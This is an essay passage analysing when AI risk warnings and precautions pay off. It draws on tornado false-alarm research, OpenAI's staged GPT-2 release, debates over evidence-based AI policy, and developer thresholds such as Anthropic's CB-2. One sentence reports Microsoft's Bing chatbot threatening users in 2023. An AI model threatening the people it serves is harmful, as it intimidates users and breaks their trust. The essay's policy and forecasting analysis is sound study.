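On average, a precaution pays when

probability of the danger × size of the harm × share of the harm averted > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of a 100-unit harm. It saves 20 units if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, so it breaks even when the probability of danger is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. At that probability, an average of 19 in every 20 such precautions are unnecessary, but the one that is needed saves 20 units, which equals the cost of all 20.

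*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, allows more false alarms. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, stopping one attack justifies up to 99 false alarms. This assumes that a warning saves the whole flock. If it saves only a fifth, the limit is 19.

False alarms may also make people less willing to listen to later warnings. Suppose each one does 1 unit of harm to the warner's credibility. A warning about a danger with probability p is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the precaution is now worth taking only if 20p is greater than 1 + (1 − p), which means p must be above 2/21, or about 9.5 percent.

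If people take precautions against 100 separate dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of being real, they spend 100 units and avert 200 units of harm. The 90 false alarms also lose them 90 units of credibility, which reduces the gain from 100 units to 10. If each danger has only a 7 percent chance of being real, the lost credibility turns a gain of 40 units into a loss of 53. A sound policy may therefore produce nine false alarms for every real danger, but it has to take the lost credibility into account.

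The break-even probability also depends on what people do about the danger. The table uses invented costs and the same harm of 100 units.

| Action | Cost | Share of harm averted | Break-even probability | With 1 unit of credibility lost per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning only | 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 18.3% |
| Delay a release | 1 | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Never release | 10 | 40% | 25% | 26.8% |

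If false alarms don't damage credibility, a public warning needs much less evidence than a refusal to release a model. But the same loss of credibility matters most for a warning issued without withholding the model, because the warner has little else to lose. The case for issuing such warnings early therefore depends heavily on whether false alarms damage trust.

A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that the warner and the audience may have different amounts to lose. A wolf may do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as a warning does, but only ten times as much for his neighbours. A twentieth false alarm could then be worthwhile for him but not for them, and nobody would respond to the next one. With AI, the mismatch can also be reversed. A developer loses sales during a delay, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people, so a developer that counts only its own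 losses will act too late.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of how much evidence a warning needs, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75 percent are false alarms. Taking shelter is usually little trouble for a family, so this rate may be reasonable as long as people keep doing it when warned.

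Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found signs that some people stop heeding warnings after false alarms. They studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. Earlier warnings affected casualties about as much as false alarms did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

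They counted casualties and did not observe what people did. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 weather events. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms did not predict people's impressions, but it did predict their behavior. The researchers estimated that the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower where that share was ten percentage points higher.

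False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent if people do not notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about this result. They also averaged each county's false alarm ratio over three years that included the year of the event. A real tornado would have lowered the ratio and given residents a better reason to shelter, so the same pattern could appear without any loss of trust.

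Lim and colleagues found no such effect in online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted. However, the ratio was high almost everywhere in this sample, averaging 87 to 88 percent, and so little variation makes an effect hard to detect.

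Most older research on hurricanes and floods found no "cry wolf" effect either. The tornado studies don't settle how much false alarms reduce credibility, but none supports the fable, in which everyone stops listening after a few false alarms.

The reason for a false alarm may matter as much as how many there are. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35 percent described a warning given without good cause. A few in the second group mentioned lies. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and telling the public why a false alarm happened. University of Washington researchers found that weather warnings worked best when they gave a probability, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings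 most effective if probability included, new research suggests*.

A false alarm about AI may damage credibility more than one about a tornado. The Weather Service has a long public record and nothing to sell, while AI developers have given few specific warnings and may profit from them. Acting on their warnings is also a much greater burden than sheltering in a basement. Sceptics still cite GPT-2 seven years later, which suggests that one famous warning can damage trust for a long time, though some of them would probably have doubted the later warnings anyway.

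### Why people keep warnings to themselves

Fear of losing credibility may also stop people from giving worthwhile warnings. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, tested this in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Half were told that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 and the anonymous group at 5.25.

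That warning would easily pass the break-even test. The virus in the scenario would kill millions, but even if it killed only one million, a 5 percent chance of that would mean 50,000 expected deaths. The vaccine would therefore cost at most $200,000 per expected life saved, which is cheap by the standards of many rich countries.

In another study, participants imagined warning about a storm that had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same, but people were more willing to pay to give the warning anonymously when the disaster was unlikely. Five hundred AI researchers likewise feared criticism more for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely but milder one. Their fear was realistic, because a sample of judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified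 if the harm did not occur.

All the participants were imagining a situation, and the differences were modest. They had no product to promote, so the results are weak evidence about a company that gains attention or investment by warning. The results are more relevant to the company's employees, who may stay silent about a small chance of disaster. Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously. Anonymity would protect experts from blame but make it harder for the public to check their motives and past accuracy.

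### The costs and benefits of withholding GPT-2

By 2024, Clark suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it instead of releasing it slowly, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". This explanation fits the Brown University students, who published their version partly to show that it was possible. It fits Connor Leahy less well, since he built a copy but then decided not to publish it. Clark also names Grover as one of the systems built in reaction, whereas Solaiman and colleagues had cited it in 2019 as evidence that other developers were becoming more cautious.

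This remains a suspicion, because nobody can observe how many copies people would have made if the model had not been withheld. If it is right, withholding the model may have averted no harm, and no probability of danger, however high, would have justified withholding it to prevent harm.

In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI, which publishes open models, claims that over 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it revealed how simple such a model was to build. If withholding the weights prevents only 1 percent of a harm of 100 units and loses 1 unit of benefit, it breaks even only when the harm is certain. The 99 percent figure is EleutherAI's judgement, not a measurement. EleutherAI also says it would withhold a vastly larger model, with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

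Withholding GPT-2 could at best delay any harm, since training such a model soon became cheap. The delay also kept people from using the better versions. Solaiman and colleagues report that programmers and writers were already using GPT-2 to complete code and correct grammar.

OpenAI gained practice, which has some value even if a model is harmless. In the earlier example, where each false alarm loses 1 unit of credibility, practice worth half a unit would lower the break-even probability from 9.5 to 7.1 percent. If the practice were worth more than 2 units, withholding even a certainly safe model would be worthwhile.

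Some of that practice reached other organisations. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations over the agreements that let research partners use the larger models. OpenAI then published a generic agreement for others to adapt. It also contributed to work on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations. Salesforce drew on that work when it decided to publish its language model CTRL. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the partnership for a deepfake detection competition.

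These benefits are modest, but the drawbacks also look modest, apart from the lasting damage to OpenAI's credibility. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview seven years later was similar. Clark and Amodei had both taken part in the GPT-2 release, so it may have had some influence on Anthropic's decision, though any company with a model that was good at hacking might have started with selected partners.

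Clark is more worried about precautions that governments impose. He calls policy "a ratchet" because governments are reluctant to give up powers, and he has become sceptical of proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide. This reluctance can greatly raise the break-even probability. If a law costs 1 unit a year and stays in force for ten years, but averts no more harm than a one-year measure would, that probability rises from 5 to 50 percent.

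OpenAI was able to end its own precaution after nine months without asking a legislature. But publishing model weights is even harder to reverse than passing a law, so either could be a permanent mistake. Clark favours a few measures that would be useful in any future, such as having governments track what AI systems can do.

### Waiting for proof

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar demand when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Several members of Congress had urged him to veto it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

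Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered that such a standard leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth launch after nine flights without disaster.

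Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing existing evidence. In 2024 nobody could point to a comparable finding about AI and mass casualties.

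The two sides moved closer in 2025. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as rely on it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up research. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help scientists reach a consensus, including about what remains uncertain. Casper and colleagues had likewise proposed 15 goals for regulation that would make risks easier to study.

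Both positions fit the break-even rule. A law that could stop a model's release imposes a greater burden than one that makes developers report their safety tests, so it needs stronger evidence. The harder disagreement is about what to do while researchers gather evidence.

The precaution in the earlier example costs 1 unit and averts 20 units of harm if the danger is real. If the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, acting immediately gains 1 unit on average, leaving credibility aside. A government could instead wait a year for research that settles the question, then pay for the precaution only if the danger is real. But a late precaution averts less harm. Waiting is better than acting immediately if the late precaution still averts 15 units, for an average gain of 1.4, but worse if it averts only 5, for an average gain of 0.4.

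Waiting is therefore much more reasonable when a model runs on a company's own computers, where the company can add safeguards later, than when a developer is about to publish the weights. In either case, if the danger is real, people may be harmed during the year in ways an earlier precaution would have prevented, even if the decision to wait was sensible.

### How to make a warning checkable

A warning is easier to judge if the people who give it test each harm they name. Clark thought OpenAI should have done this for GPT-2. To test impersonation, for instance, OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on volunteers' old messages, had a human impostor write fakes too, and asked the volunteers' friends to pick out the fakes. If the human had fooled them just as often with little effort, the experiment would have shown that the model added little.

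Forecasts can also include dates and probabilities. The LessWrong essay proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them. One common method, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one of 20 possible disasters happens, someone who gave each a 5 percent chance scores 0.0475, while someone who gave each a 50 percent chance scores 0.25.

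Scoring therefore reveals exaggeration but can easily miss complacency. A forecaster who called all 20 disasters impossible, including the one that happened, would score 0.05, almost as good as the careful forecaster. Telling the two apart reliably would take many forecasts, and AI developers have published few.

People may draw the wrong conclusion when several warnings pass without harm. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Woods (2022) imagines villagers who treat each 5 percent warning as a claim of certainty and stop listening when no wolf comes. If the boy's estimate is right and the risks are independent, ten such warnings in a row will pass without a wolf about 60 percent of the time.

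Outside testers can check a developer's claims if they test the right model and have enough time. Mowshowitz noted in November 2026 that METR had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He also suspected, from the details of METR's findings, that METR had been able to run only a few tests.

A developer can also decide before a test which result would change its mind. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not done this for CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. He had the same question about the company's next threshold for hacking, and admitted he did not know how to find the right answer.

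Anthropic could set a threshold using scores it already collects. In its biology exercises, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Before the next exercise, the company could announce that, say, two reports scoring 6 or more would count as crossing CB-2. If a model produced them, Anthropic would have to tighten its safeguards or explain publicly why the test was wrong.

The threshold for AI research is a number, a doubling in the rate of progress, so outsiders could argue about whether Anthropic had reached it. But Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold by the company's central estimate and possibly above it by the upper end of the confidence interval. A developer therefore has to choose in advance which figure will count. The upper end is a sensible choice if crossing the threshold only means extra monitoring, because an unnecessary precaution would be a small burden, but a developer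 can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before halting development.
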